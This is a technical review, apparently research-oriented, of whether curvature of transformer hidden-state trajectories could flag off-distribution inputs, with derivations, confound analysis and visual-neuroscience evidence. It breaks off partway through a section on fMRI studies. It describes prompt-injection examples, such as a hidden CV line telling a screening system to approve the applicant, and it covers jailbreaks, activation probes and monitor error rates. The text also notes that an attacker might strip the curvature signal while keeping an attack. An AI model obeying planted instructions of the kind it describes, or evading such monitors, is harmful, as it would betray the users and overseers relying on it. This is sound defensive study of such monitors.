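# Trajectory curvature in transformer hidden states as a detector of off-distribution context

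## The proposal and the terms it needs

Trajectory curvature measures how sharply a language model's internal state changes direction as the model reads each successive word or word fragment. Researchers have mostly studied it to understand how models predict the next word. It could also be used to detect *off-distribution context*, which is input that differs from some stated collection of normal inputs. Examples might include text that an attacker has planted or a prompt written to get around a model's safety training. If the internal state follows a fairly smooth path on ordinary text and a crooked one on strange text, software running alongside the model could measure the curvature and flag input that makes the path bend too much.

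### From text to hidden states

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, a type of neural network that works on lists of numbers. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks, and gives each an ID number. The model uses this number to look up the token's *embedding* in a table. The embedding is a list of numbers that one can treat as a vector (*Curved Inference*, 2025). Context has no effect at this stage, so "bank" has the same embedding in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans.

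The model then revises the vector in stages, its *layers*. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, so that "river" can affect "bank", and a feed-forward network then processes each token's vector separately. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress that neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on. What stands at a token's position after any layer is therefore the original embedding plus everything the layers so far have contributed, and this running sum is the *residual stream*. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the update at one position is

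$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$. That vector is the token's *hidden state* at that layer. From the hidden state after the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model until these predictions fit a very large body of text.

In the models considered here, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. For example, the hidden state at the fourth token depends only on the first four tokens. Each new token adds a vector without changing the earlier ones, so the path through the hidden states grows as the model reads the text.

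*Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories* (Hosseini and Fedorenko, 2023) uses the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" as its illustration. GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019, has 48 layers and represents each token after each layer as a hidden state of 1,600 numbers. If each word is one token, the sentence after any one layer, such as the twentieth, is nine points in a 1,600-dimensional space. Joining the points in reading order gives a path with eight steps and seven corners. The *curvature* at a corner is the angle between the step into it and the step out of it, so an angle of 0 degrees means the path goes straight on. This angle is defined the same way in 1,600 dimensions as in two.

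### Three paths that share a name

Papers use "trajectory" for several different things. A grid of the fox sentence's hidden states helps distinguish them. It has one column for each of the nine tokens and one row for each of the 48 layers, so it holds 432 vectors.

A *token trajectory* runs along a row, from word to word at a fixed layer. *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (Barenholtz, 2026) illustrates the idea with the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell". Most people take "raced" as the main verb, and each following word supports that reading until "fell" makes it impossible. (The sentence means that the horse that someone raced past the barn fell.) In Barenholtz's account, the interpretation builds momentum in one direction until the last word throws it off course. Curvature, without a qualifier, means the bending of a token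 trajectory.

A *layer trajectory* instead follows one token's hidden state up a column, from layer to layer. For example, "bank" may start as an embedding with no context and become a vector that reflects a river's edge. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) summarises changes of this kind across a whole prompt as a single point with nine coordinates, four of which describe how the direction of change varies between adjacent layers.

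A *conversation trajectory* has one point per turn of a dialogue. In *NeuroFilter*, Das and Fioretto (2026) store one hidden state per user turn, always from the same layer and by default at the last token of the prompt. For example, an insurance agent might ask a medical assistant whether a claim has arrived, then when the patient last visited, then which department the visit was to. The agent never asks for the diagnosis, but the three points may drift towards where such a request would lie. Das and Fioretto track this cumulative drift and call it activation velocity.

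The three paths can differ in curvature. A row of the grid can be nearly straight while the columns that cross it zigzag, because the steps along a row are differences between tokens' hidden states and the steps up a column are the layers' updates. So evidence that attacks distort layer trajectories does not by itself establish anything about token curvature.

### The argument in four claims

The case for using curvature to detect off-distribution context rests on four successive claims. Each can fail even if the earlier ones hold, and they need different kinds of evidence.

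1. *Training on prediction straightens natural sequences.* The idea comes from research on vision, and Hosseini and Fedorenko carried it over to language. If the last few points lie on a line, one can find the next by taking another step along it, so a model under pressure to predict should learn to lay text out in straighter paths. The fall in average curvature from the first layer to a later one is called *straightening*. To test the claim, researchers run the same sentences through a trained model and an untrained one of identical design, which separates the effect of training from that of the architecture. They can also follow one model through copies saved during its training.

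2. *The model straightens unnatural context less.* This needs texts that differ in naturalness and in as little else as possible. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, shuffle the tokens within each passage, which keeps the vocabulary and the length and destroys the order. A graded version of the claim applies within natural text. King, Fedorenko and Hosseini (2026), in *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, start from the expectation that a sentence which is hard to predict will follow a more curved path than an easy one. They compare curvature with *next-token entropy*, a measure of how widely the model's prediction spreads over the possible next tokens.

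3. *The difference is large enough to see in one input.* Average curvature over thousands of sentences can differ between two groups beyond any statistical doubt while the groups overlap almost completely. Two countries may differ reliably in average height, and you still could not tell a stranger's nationality with a tape measure. A monitor has to judge the one prompt in front of it, so the evidence that counts is the spread of individual scores.

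4. *The bending marks the contexts one wants to catch.* A table, a snippet of code or a switch of language might bend the path with nobody attacking anything, and an attack in fluent prose might not bend it at all. Only tests on real attacks can settle this, and the harmless inputs in those tests have to resemble the attacks in length, format and topic. Saghir, for example, compares normal and anomalous texts within groups of similar token length. Without that step, a score that merely tracked length would look like a detector whenever the attacks happened to be longer.

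King and colleagues also push hidden states along or across the path and record how the prediction changes. These experiments bear on why curvature and uncertainty go together. A detector could work without that explanation as long as the association held, but the explanation would matter for judging whether an attacker could remove the curvature and keep the attack.

### What counts as off-distribution

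The fourth claim is only as precise as the phrase "contexts one wants to catch". Authors use "off-distribution", "out-of-distribution" or "OOD" loosely, for at least three situations.

"Off-distribution" sometimes means unlike the training data, and a string of random characters is the clearest example. The boundary is hard to draw for models trained on much of the internet, since almost any kind of text may have appeared there. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, acknowledge this difficulty and set up a small case where they can control how far a text is from the training data. They train a model from scratch, character by character, on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expect to contain no spelling mistakes. Then they add typos to a chosen share of the words. The model has essentially never seen a typo, so a text with more misspelt words is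 further from its training data.

Someone running a particular service may instead mean text unlike what that service normally receives. A poem sent to a billing assistant would qualify because it differs from the usual questions about invoices and refunds, even though the underlying model was trained on many poems and may predict this one well. Saghir explicitly adopts this definition, treating an input as OOD if it differs from the deployment's reference, whether or not similar text appeared in training. Under this definition, no property of the text alone makes it anomalous, since the same poem would be routine at a literary magazine.

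Other text is ordinary in every respect except that it contains an instruction its writer had no authority to give. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox might read a message that ends with a polite request to forward the latest invoice to a new address. Placing such unauthorised instructions in material a model reads is called *prompt injection*. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve it for interview. David C argues that a language model has no built-in distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering,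 the manipulation of people through plausible requests.

Recent definitions of injection depend on who is speaking. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) draws the boundary by the authority a source has over the decision that the attack targets. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) describes the same malicious email arriving once from outside an organisation and once from a colleague inside it. The system's policy may trust one sender and not the other, although even a trusted sender cannot authorise everything. A given model computes the same hidden states for two prompts with the same tokens, so no score computed from those states can distinguish the prompts. A score can therefore separate an authorised request from an unauthorised one only if the context contains a difference between them, such as the sender's address, and that difference affects the hidden-state trajectory.

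*Jailbreaks* can fall under more than one of these meanings. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse, and it may look like gibberish or well-written fiction. Suresh and colleagues count jailbreaks as OOD, along with typos. A detector that catches gibberish jailbreaks may still miss those written as fiction.

### Monitors and their errors

A *monitor* here computes a score while the model is running and flags an input when the score passes a threshold. The obvious monitor is a second language model that reads everything the first one reads. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first.

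A *probe* uses less compute. It is a small classifier trained on hidden states from labelled examples. The simplest kind multiplies each number in a hidden state by a learned weight, adds up the results and compares the total with the threshold. The model has already computed the hidden states, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic. Even that can add up, since a service may run many probes at once, one for each kind of misuse. *GateWatch* (2026) starts from this situation.

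A probe still needs examples of what it should catch. David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because attacks can be reworded endlessly, and a probe trained on last year's attacks may have the same problem to a lesser degree. To avoid needing labelled attacks, the defender can instead collect a *reference set* of inputs on which the model behaves as it should, and the detector scores each new input by how far it departs from them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) calls this the trusted set, and *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also fits detectors to trusted data. The set need not be large, since Saghir uses 200 to 250 normal examples per task.

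Curvature would fit this scheme. A developer would measure it on a few hundred normal inputs, note the usual range, and flag any input whose trajectory curves more than that. Most of the appeal is that this requires no second model and no labelled attacks. It does require access to the hidden states, which a company running its own model has but a customer using a closed model over the internet generally does not. The developer also has to decide beforehand whether high or low curvature is suspicious, because using labelled attacks to decide would make the method depend on labels.

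One measure of how well such a score works is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three normal inputs have average curvatures of 98, 101 and 104 degrees and three attacks have 100, 105 and 107 (invented figures). The attack scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of an attack and a normal input, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a lower value means the score tends to rank normal inputs above anomalous ones.

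The *false-positive rate* is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags, and it depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 103 degrees, the monitor catches two of the three attacks and flags one normal input in three. At 106 degrees, it catches one attack and flags no normal inputs. The AUROC is 0.78 at both thresholds. If a service handles a million harmless requests a day, a false-positive rate of 1 per cent means 10,000 false alarms.

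## What the curvature number measures

Let $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ be the hidden states of a text's $n$ tokens after one layer. The step from one token to the next is

$$v_k = x_{k+1} - x_k$$

and the curvature at each corner is the angle between successive steps:

$$c_k = \arccos\left(\frac{v_{k+1}\cdot v_k}{|v_{k+1}|\,|v_k|}\right)$$

The dot product in the numerator multiplies the two steps coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. Dividing by the lengths of the steps gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A text's curvature is the mean of its $n-2$ angles.

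Suppose four tokens have hidden states with two coordinates each: (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (1, 1). The steps between them are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, 0). The first two steps have a dot product of 1 and lengths of 1 and √2, so the cosine is 0.71 and the angle is 45 degrees. The second and third have a dot product of −1, so the cosine is −0.71 and the angle is 135 degrees. The mean angle is 90 degrees, the same as for a path with two right-angled turns. Doubling every coordinate would double the steps but leave both angles unchanged. The measure therefore ignores how far the hidden state moves, and a turn between tiny steps counts as much as the same turn between large ones.

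To get straightening, Hosseini and colleagues subtract a later layer's mean angle from the first layer's, so a positive number means a straighter path. (Hosseini and Fedorenko subtract the other way round and report the same change as a negative number.)

A mean over the whole text gives one score per text. King and colleagues wanted a score at every token, so they average the three most recent angles:

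$$C_k = \tfrac{1}{3}\left(c_{k-4} + c_{k-3} + c_{k-2}\right)$$

Three angles span five hidden states, from $x_{k-4}$ to $x_k$. The formula doesn't use later tokens, so a monitor could compute the curvature while the model is still processing the input.

### Why chance is 120 degrees

A curvature value is hard to interpret without knowing what curvature a path with no structure would have. Suppose each hidden state is an independent random draw from the same distribution in many dimensions. Successive steps then tend to partly reverse each other, so the angle between them is usually wider than the near-right angle typical of unrelated directions in many dimensions. This happens because the steps share a point. The state $x_2$ enters the first step, $x_2 - x_1$, with a plus sign and the second, $x_3 - x_2$, with a minus sign. If $x_2$ lies far out in some direction, the path goes out to it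 and then comes back.

If the states are independent, the angle between the two steps is about 120 degrees. With the states measured from their common mean, we write $s^2$ for their average squared length. Products of different states average to zero. The steps share only $x_2$, which enters them with opposite signs, so their dot product averages $-s^2$. Each step is the difference of two independent states, so its squared length averages $2s^2$. The cosine of the angle is therefore close to $-s^2/2s^2 = -1/2$. Geometrically, three random points in many dimensions form a nearly equilateral triangle, so a path along two of its sides turns by about $180 - 60 = 120$ degrees at the corner.

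Hosseini and Fedorenko checked this by simulating 8,408 random paths of 6 to 19 points in 1,600 dimensions, the size of GPT-2 XL's hidden states. The distribution of curvatures peaked at 119.99 degrees. Real sentences in that model's input layer also have a curvature of about 120 degrees.

Other simple paths give different values:

| Path | Cosine between successive steps | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Steady movement in one direction | 1 | 0° |
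| Independent steps (a random walk) | 0 | 90° |
| Independent points | −1/2 | 120° |
| Alternation between two points | −1 | 180° |

The path in the last row alternates between two points. It is perfectly predictable but has the maximum possible curvature, so curvature is not a measure of unpredictability.

### How little order a straighter path needs

In GPT-2 XL the average angle falls from about 120 degrees to roughly 110 in the middle layers. To see how much structure that requires, let $\rho_1$ be the correlation between hidden states one token apart and $\rho_2$ the correlation between states two tokens apart. If these stay the same along the text, the calculation above generalises to

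$$\cos c \approx \frac{2\rho_1 - 1 - \rho_2}{2(1-\rho_1)}$$

The simplest path with any memory is a first-order autoregressive one. Each state keeps a fixed fraction $r$ of the previous state and adds fresh noise, so $\rho_1 = r$ and $\rho_2 = r^2$. The formula then reduces to

$$\cos c \approx -\frac{1-r}{2}$$

With $r = 0$ this gives the chance value of 120 degrees. An angle of 110 degrees has a cosine of −0.342, which requires an $r$ of only 0.32. An $r$ of 0.65 gives 100 degrees, and even as $r$ approaches 1 the angle never drops below 90. So the angle can fall from 120 to 110 degrees without the path moving in a consistent direction, as long as each hidden state is a little similar to the one before it.

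Angles of this size fit poorly with the idea that a model predicts by continuing a line. Suppose all steps have length $L$. At 110 degrees, repeating the last step gives a guess about $1.64L$ from the next hidden state, while guessing that the state will not move gives an error of only $L$. Repeating the step is the better guess only when the angle is below 60 degrees. "Straighter" in this literature therefore usually means less jagged than chance, and the path is still far from a line. This doesn't rule out extrapolation, because the angle combines all 1,600 dimensions, and a few of them could follow a smooth course that noise in the others obscures.

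Hosseini and Fedorenko acknowledge two possible explanations for their results. Training on prediction may favour straight paths directly, or it may favour features that change slowly, such as the topic, which would make the path smoother as a side effect. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the useful context is sometimes long and sometimes short. If models straightened the paths for all such data, that would support the first explanation.

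There is independent evidence that hidden states retain information about earlier context. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) reconstructed tokens' hidden states from the states before them and, with 500 tokens of context, accounted for up to 80 per cent of the variance. The paper then split each state into a predictable part, which carries slowly changing information about the context, and a novel part, which carries what the current token adds.

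That 80 per cent can't be used as $r$ in the formula, because it comes from combining many earlier states and is a poor measure of how similar neighbouring states are. The angle also depends on how fast the slow part changes. Anything that stays constant from one token to the next cancels when one state is subtracted from the other, so a topic that holds for a whole page hardly affects the path. Features that persist for only a few tokens do straighten it. Suppose 80 per cent of the variance belongs to a component with a correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring tokens, and the rest is independent at each token. The angle is then still about 119 degrees. If the component's correlation is 0.5 instead, the angle is about 109 degrees.

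### Tokens with very long vectors

Some of the bending and straightening may be unrelated to the meaning of the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a few tokens have hidden states with enormous values in one or two coordinates. In one example from a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest value was 2,622, while the median was 0.2. These tokens also tend to be *attention sinks*, which receive much of the attention from other tokens regardless of their own meaning.

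One such token in the middle of a text affects three angles. The step into it comes almost entirely from its own huge vector, so it is roughly at right angles to the ordinary step before. The step out reverses the step in, at an angle of nearly 180 degrees. The next ordinary step is at about 90 degrees to the step out. The mean of 90, 180 and 90 is 120, exactly the chance value. If the sentence has seven other angles of 110 degrees each, its mean rises to 113, and nearly a third of the straightening disappears.

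The effect is different when the long vector belongs to the first token, because it then enters only one angle, which is about 90 degrees. If every other angle is at the chance value, this lowers the mean by $30/(n-2)$ degrees, so the text looks straighter even though the later angles haven't changed. The drop is 7.5 degrees for a text of six tokens, 3 degrees for twelve and less than 2 for nineteen.

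This is a real concern for the early results, because Sun and colleagues list GPT-2 among the models in which only the starting token has massive activations. These values emerge in the early layers, hold steady through the middle ones and disappear near the end, much as straightening does. Hosseini and Fedorenko averaged over every angle in sentences of 6 to 19 words, without excluding any token. Comparing trained with untrained models doesn't remove the problem, because training also produces the long vectors. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, saw them appear after about 1,000 training steps in two Pythia models.

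But the first token is unlikely to explain the whole fall in curvature. In a twelve-token sentence, it could account for perhaps 2 or 3 degrees out of 10. King and colleagues analyse only positions after the sixth token, so their three-angle window never includes the first token. They still find that curvature falls towards the middle layers.

LLaMA2-7B has these long vectors at the first full stop or line break as well as at the start, and Mistral-7B and Phi-2 can also have them at commas and at words such as "and" or "of". Two texts could therefore differ in curvature because of their punctuation. Leaving these tokens out of the calculation should lose little information about the text. When Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B with their average values, the model performed almost exactly as before, which suggests that the values are nearly constant whatever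 the input.

Another option is to measure curvature on rescaled hidden states. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) describes how massive activations persist in the residual stream until late layers cancel them with matching values of the opposite sign. Each attention or feed-forward computation, however, uses a copy of the hidden state rescaled to a standard length. On these copies, a token with massive activations has the same length as any other, so it would bend the path about as much as any unrelated point. The paper also shows that changing how the model rescales can suppress massive activations without making its text predictions worse. A curvature threshold chosen for one design may therefore be wrong for another, even if both models handle the text equally well.

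### Other measures of a path's shape

Researchers often report several geometric measures together, and agreement between them is only reassuring if they could have disagreed. *Menger curvature* is the clearest case where they mostly could not. It takes three successive points, draws the circle through them and returns one divided by the circle's radius. In general this depends on the distances between the points as well as on the angle. Hosseini and colleagues, however, first rescale every step to length 1. The triangle then has two sides of length 1, a third side of length $2\cos(c/2)$ and an area of $\tfrac{1}{2}\sin c$, where $c$ is the usual angle. Menger curvature is four times the area divided by the product of the sides, so

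$$\kappa = \frac{2\sin c}{2\cos(c/2)} = 2\sin(c/2)$$

This value is 0 for a straight path, 1.64 for a 110-degree turn, 1.73 for a 120-degree turn and 2 for a complete reversal. It uses the same angles as before but gives less weight to differences among the sharpest turns.

The weighting can still matter. Hosseini and colleagues gave a model random walks over a grid of words and compared walks early in the context with walks late in it. The effect size $d$, the gap between the two group means in standard deviations, was 0.75 when they measured straightening with the angle and 1.39 with Menger curvature. The Menger effect may be larger because a random walk sometimes returns to the word it has just left. These reversals produce angles near 180 degrees, where Menger curvature changes little with the angle, so chance differences in the number of reversals add less noise. The larger Menger effect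 isn't a second, independent sign of straightening.

*Effective dimensionality* does add information. It estimates how many directions the hidden states spread out in. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the states vary most, then the next most variable direction at right angles to it, and so on, with variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ The effective dimensionality is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

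Three directions with equal variance give 3, and variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18, or 2. *Elongation* compares only the two largest variances, as $1 - \lambda_2/\lambda_1$. It is 0.75 in the second example and reaches 1 when all the variation lies along one line.

Curvature depends heavily on the order of the points, unlike effective dimensionality and elongation. A path that jumps back and forth between the ends of a line has an effective dimensionality of 1, an elongation of 1 and a curvature of 180 degrees. A path that visits 36 evenly spaced points around a circle in order has an effective dimensionality of 2, an elongation of 0 and a curvature of only 10 degrees. In the grid task, the late walks were less jagged, and their states were also more concentrated, with lower effective dimensionality ($d = 1.37$) and greater elongation ($d = 0.93$).

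Long vectors can distort these measures too, and more severely. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues prove that when one token's vector is much longer than the others, a single direction must dominate the set of hidden states. In the models they studied, the first token's vector grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If a text includes such a token, its effective dimensionality and elongation will both be near 1, however varied its other tokens are. When they blocked the computation in LLaMA3-8B that makes the first token's vector so long, most of this apparent compression went away.

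*Linear extrapolation error* comes closest to testing whether a model's path continues in a line. Barenholtz fits a straight line to the hidden states of the previous three words, extends it by one step and measures the distance to the actual next state. For three earlier states the prediction works out as

$$\hat{x}_4 = \frac{4x_3 + x_2 - 2x_1}{3}$$

In the four-point example, extrapolating from the first three points gives (3, 1.33). The fourth point is at (1, 1), so the error is 2.03. Doubling all the coordinates would double the error but leave the angles unchanged. Extrapolation error therefore depends on the size of the movements as well as their direction.

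Barenholtz also compares the direction of the fitted line with the direction of the next step, using the absolute value of the cosine. The average at layer 6 of the smallest GPT-2 model is 0.44, and Barenholtz takes 0.029, the value for two random vectors in 768 dimensions, as the chance level. That baseline is too low because the fitted line and the next step share the state $x_3$. Independent points would give a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. The observed 0.44 is slightly below that, and an autoregressive path with an $r$ of about 0.2 would produce it. The same path gives about 0.09 for the step after next, which no longer shares a point with the line, and Barenholtz observes 0.10. We would expect these figures from weakly related hidden states that tend to double back, so they aren't good evidence that the path keeps its direction.

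### Layer, window and unit

A curvature score also depends on where and how it is measured. Straightening compares two layers, so it can be large because the path is smooth in the later layer or because it is unusually jagged in the first. For example, the path of a text that repeats "yes no yes no" may alternate in the first layer, with angles near 180 degrees. If the angles in a middle layer are 120 degrees, the text has straightened by 60 degrees but only reached the angle expected by chance. A monitor that uses the angle itself could therefore rank texts differently from one that uses straightening. Researchers can also change the score by choosing different layers. Hosseini and colleagues average over layers 15 to 25 of a 46-layer model. Trying every layer on the test data and reporting the best one will overstate how well the score works.

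The window length determines how much a short disturbance raises the score. Suppose a prompt of 1,000 tokens contains a planted instruction that raises 20 of its angles by 10 degrees each. The prompt's mean rises by only 0.2 degrees. The mean over a three-angle window inside the instruction would rise by the full 10 degrees, but windows that short would give the prompt nearly a thousand scores, each of which could cause a false alarm. King and colleagues chose three angles because longer windows didn't improve their predictions of next-token entropy, and the best length for finding an attack could well be different. Position in the text also matters. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlations between hidden states change along a text and that the states spread into more dimensions as the context grows, so a reference set of short prompts may be a poor guide to what is normal in long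 ones.

The points on the path can be tokens or words. Hosseini and Fedorenko mostly use tokens but switch to words when they compare curvature with surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is. Barenholtz uses words and takes the hidden state at each word's last token. Skipping tokens makes a path look more bent. On an autoregressive path with an $r$ of 0.32, using every token gives an angle of 110 degrees. Using every second token lowers the correlation between neighbouring points to about 0.10 and raises the angle to 117 degrees. Rare words, misspellings and computer code often split into more tokens than ordinary prose, so the choice of unit can change the difference in curvature between normal and unusual text.

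## Human perception, the brain and artificial vision

The idea that prediction favours straight paths began as a hypothesis about sight. The pixel values of a video can change erratically from frame to frame even when a viewer sees smooth movement. For example, a pixel's brightness jumps when a sharp edge crosses it. In 2019, Olivier Hénaff, Robbe Goris and Eero Simoncelli proposed that the visual system re-encodes natural scenes so that they follow straighter paths, which make the next moment easier to extrapolate. They did not expect it to straighten sequences that never occur in nature, and thought it might even make those more curved.

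### Inferring a path from what people can tell apart

Nobody can directly measure where an image lies in a person's perceptual space, so the three researchers estimated the distances between images. On each trial, an observer saw three still images for 200 milliseconds each, with half-second gaps. The first and last were different frames of the same clip, and the middle one was a copy of one of them. The observer then said whether the first or the last was the odd one out. People find this easier when the two frames look less alike, so the proportion of correct answers indicates how far apart the frames are in perception.

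The distances between all pairs of frames determine the shape of the path. If three successive frames are separated by steps of length $d$ and the path turns by an angle $c$ at the middle one, the first and third are $2d\cos(c/2)$ apart. The researchers assumed that random noise limits people's judgements. In units of that noise, the probability of a correct answer for two frames at distance $D$ is

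$$P(D) = \Phi\left(\tfrac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\left(\tfrac{D}{2}\right) + \Phi\left(-\tfrac{D}{\sqrt2}\right)\Phi\left(-\tfrac{D}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. (The full model also allows for lapses of attention.) Suppose neighbouring frames are one unit apart, which gives 60 per cent correct answers. If the path is straight, the first and third frames are two units apart and the observer should get 79 per cent right. With a right-angled turn the figure drops to 68 per cent. With a turn of 120 degrees it is 60 per cent again, because the third frame is then no further from the first than the second is.

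Each observer did 1,000 trials per clip, or about 18 for each of the 55 pairs of frames. The researchers estimated the most likely curvature after averaging over many paths that could have produced the answers. With so few trials, measuring the angles of the single best-fitting path would have pulled the estimate towards 90 degrees, the usual angle between random directions in many dimensions. As a control, they also simulated observers, each with a real observer's ability to tell successive frames apart but an internal path exactly as curved as the path of the pixels.

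Eighteen people took part, and the main analysis used 35 observer-clip pairs. The 12 natural clips had 11 frames each and showed subjects such as water, bees and people walking. Each clip had an artificial counterpart that faded from its first frame to its last. A fade is a straight line in pixel space, but its middle frames are double exposures that nobody sees in the world. A third set of sequences gradually changed the contrast of a single picture, as arriving fog does. These sequences are also straight in pixel space, but they look natural.

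| Sequence | Curvature of the pixels | Median change in people | Median change in simulated observers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural clip | high (99° in one example) | −23° | +4° |
| Fade between two frames | 0° | +53° | +29° |
| Change of contrast | 0° | +31° | +21° |

All three results fit the hypothesis. The simulated observers are needed to interpret the two lower rows, because noise can only raise a curvature estimate above zero. Their internal paths are straight, yet they show an apparent rise of 29 degrees for fades, so only the further 24 degrees is evidence of bending. People bent the contrast sequences significantly less than the fades, which rules out the possibility that vision bends every path that is straight in pixels.

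As with straightening in a language model, ranking sequences by their change in curvature can give a different order from ranking them by their final angle. A natural clip that starts at 99 degrees and straightens by the median 23 degrees ends at 76, still more curved than a fade that starts at 0 and ends at 53. The two rankings should differ less for text if all kinds of text start at about the same angle, as ordinary sentences do in GPT-2 XL's input layer.

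### Recordings from visual cortex

Perceptual judgements don't show where in the brain the straightening happens. Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, looked for it in V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input. They recorded from seven groups of 13 to 66 neural units in four anaesthetised macaques. The stimuli were ten natural clips at two magnifications and a matching fade for each. The researchers presented the frames one at a time, in random order with blanks between them, then put the responses back into the clip's order. This removes any contribution from motion-detecting cells or adaptation to earlier frames, so the experiment isolates V1's response to each still image.

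The path here has one coordinate per neuron. Measuring angles between average responses would ignore that a neuron responds differently each time it receives the same picture, and that neighbouring neurons tend to vary together. If two neurons usually rise and fall together, a frame that raises one and lowers the other is easier to distinguish from ordinary variation than a frame that raises both. The team therefore fitted a statistical model of the responses, including the shared variation, and defined the distance between two frames by how well the responses distinguish them. They then inferred the curvature from these distances, much as in the perceptual study. When they treated the neurons as independent, many of the angles changed greatly, some upwards and some downwards.

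The control was a simulated population of neurons with the same noise but a path as curved as the pixel path. The *relative curvature* is the estimate for the real population minus the average estimate for the simulated one. In the main example, the pixel path has a curvature of 83 degrees and the neural path 19, and the relative curvature is −69 degrees. Most results were much less extreme. The median was −9.9 degrees over 127 datasets, each containing one population's responses to one natural movie. For the fades, it was +24.4 degrees over 119 datasets. Both medians are clearly different from zero.

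Only 23 of the 127 natural datasets (18 per cent) were significantly straighter than the simulated population when tested individually. For the fades, a quarter of the estimates fell outside the range expected from the simulation. Noise in the recordings is part of the reason. A monitor on a language model would not have this problem, because software can compute the angles between hidden states exactly. But straightening also varied between movies. V1 straightened dense textures such as a prairie more than isolated objects, and one clip of a smiling face showed no straightening on average. Similar differences between normal inputs would widen the range of curvature values that any monitor has to treat as normal.

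V1 also bent unnatural sequences less consistently than it straightened natural ones. Natural clips that it straightened strongly at one magnification tended to be straightened strongly at the other, with a correlation of 0.80 over ten clips. The correlation between two frame rates was 0.71. For the fades, the corresponding correlations were 0.23 and 0.14, neither distinguishable from zero. Hénaff and colleagues conclude that straightening is a property of the natural sequence, while bending is an erratic by-product of nonlinear processing. They argue that the visual system can't be designed to bend unnatural sequences, because such sequences don't occur in the world. These results are a reason to doubt that the amount of bending measures how unnatural an input is.

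A simple model of V1 helps to explain the straightening. The model was fitted to each neuron's responses to noise patterns and moving stripes, then used to predict the paths for the movies. Its predictions correlated with the measured relative curvature at 0.63 for natural movies, but only 0.02 for fades. Much of its success came from *complex cells*, which respond to an edge of a given orientation anywhere within a small region. When an object shifts slightly, such a cell's response changes gradually, while pixel values change abruptly. A general tolerance to small movements therefore accounts for some of the pattern, without a mechanism that checks whether a scene is natural. The model was far from complete, as it predicted a median change of only −0.6 degrees for the natural movies.

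Straightening is also much weaker in V1 than in perception. Nguyen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The second visual area straightens natural video trajectories*, tested two possible reasons. One was the position of the pictures, which covered both central and peripheral vision in the perceptual study but only the periphery in the V1 recordings. They measured people's perceptual curvature for six sequences at different distances from the centre of gaze. The median change was −45.7 degrees in the fovea, at the centre, −58.8 in the parafovea around it and −40.4 in the periphery. Since straightening remained strong in the periphery, position can't account for most of the gap.

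The other possibility is that later stages of vision add to the effect. In two awake macaques viewing 16 videos, the median change in curvature was −2.7 degrees in V1 and −10.5 in V2, the next area along. An earlier abstract by Bai, Hénaff and colleagues (2019), *Neural straightening of natural image sequences in macaque V1 and V2*, reports the same ordering from four populations in V1 and three in V2, and found that fades produced significantly curved paths. It also used 16 videos and awake macaques, so the two abstracts may share recordings and shouldn't count as independent replications. Even in V2 the change is about a quarter of what people show in the periphery, so areas that these experiments didn't record would have to account for most of the perceptual effect.

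### Two listeners and one story

There is far less evidence of temporal straightening in the brain's processing of language. In *Temporal Straightening as a Predictive Mechanism in Human Language Processing*, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2025) analysed existing functional MRI scans of two people who had each listened ten times to the same story of about ten minutes from The Moth Radio Hour. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain tissue called voxels. The researchers chose four regions, from the auditory cortex, which handles sound, to the prefrontal cortex, which they place at the top of the language hierarchy.

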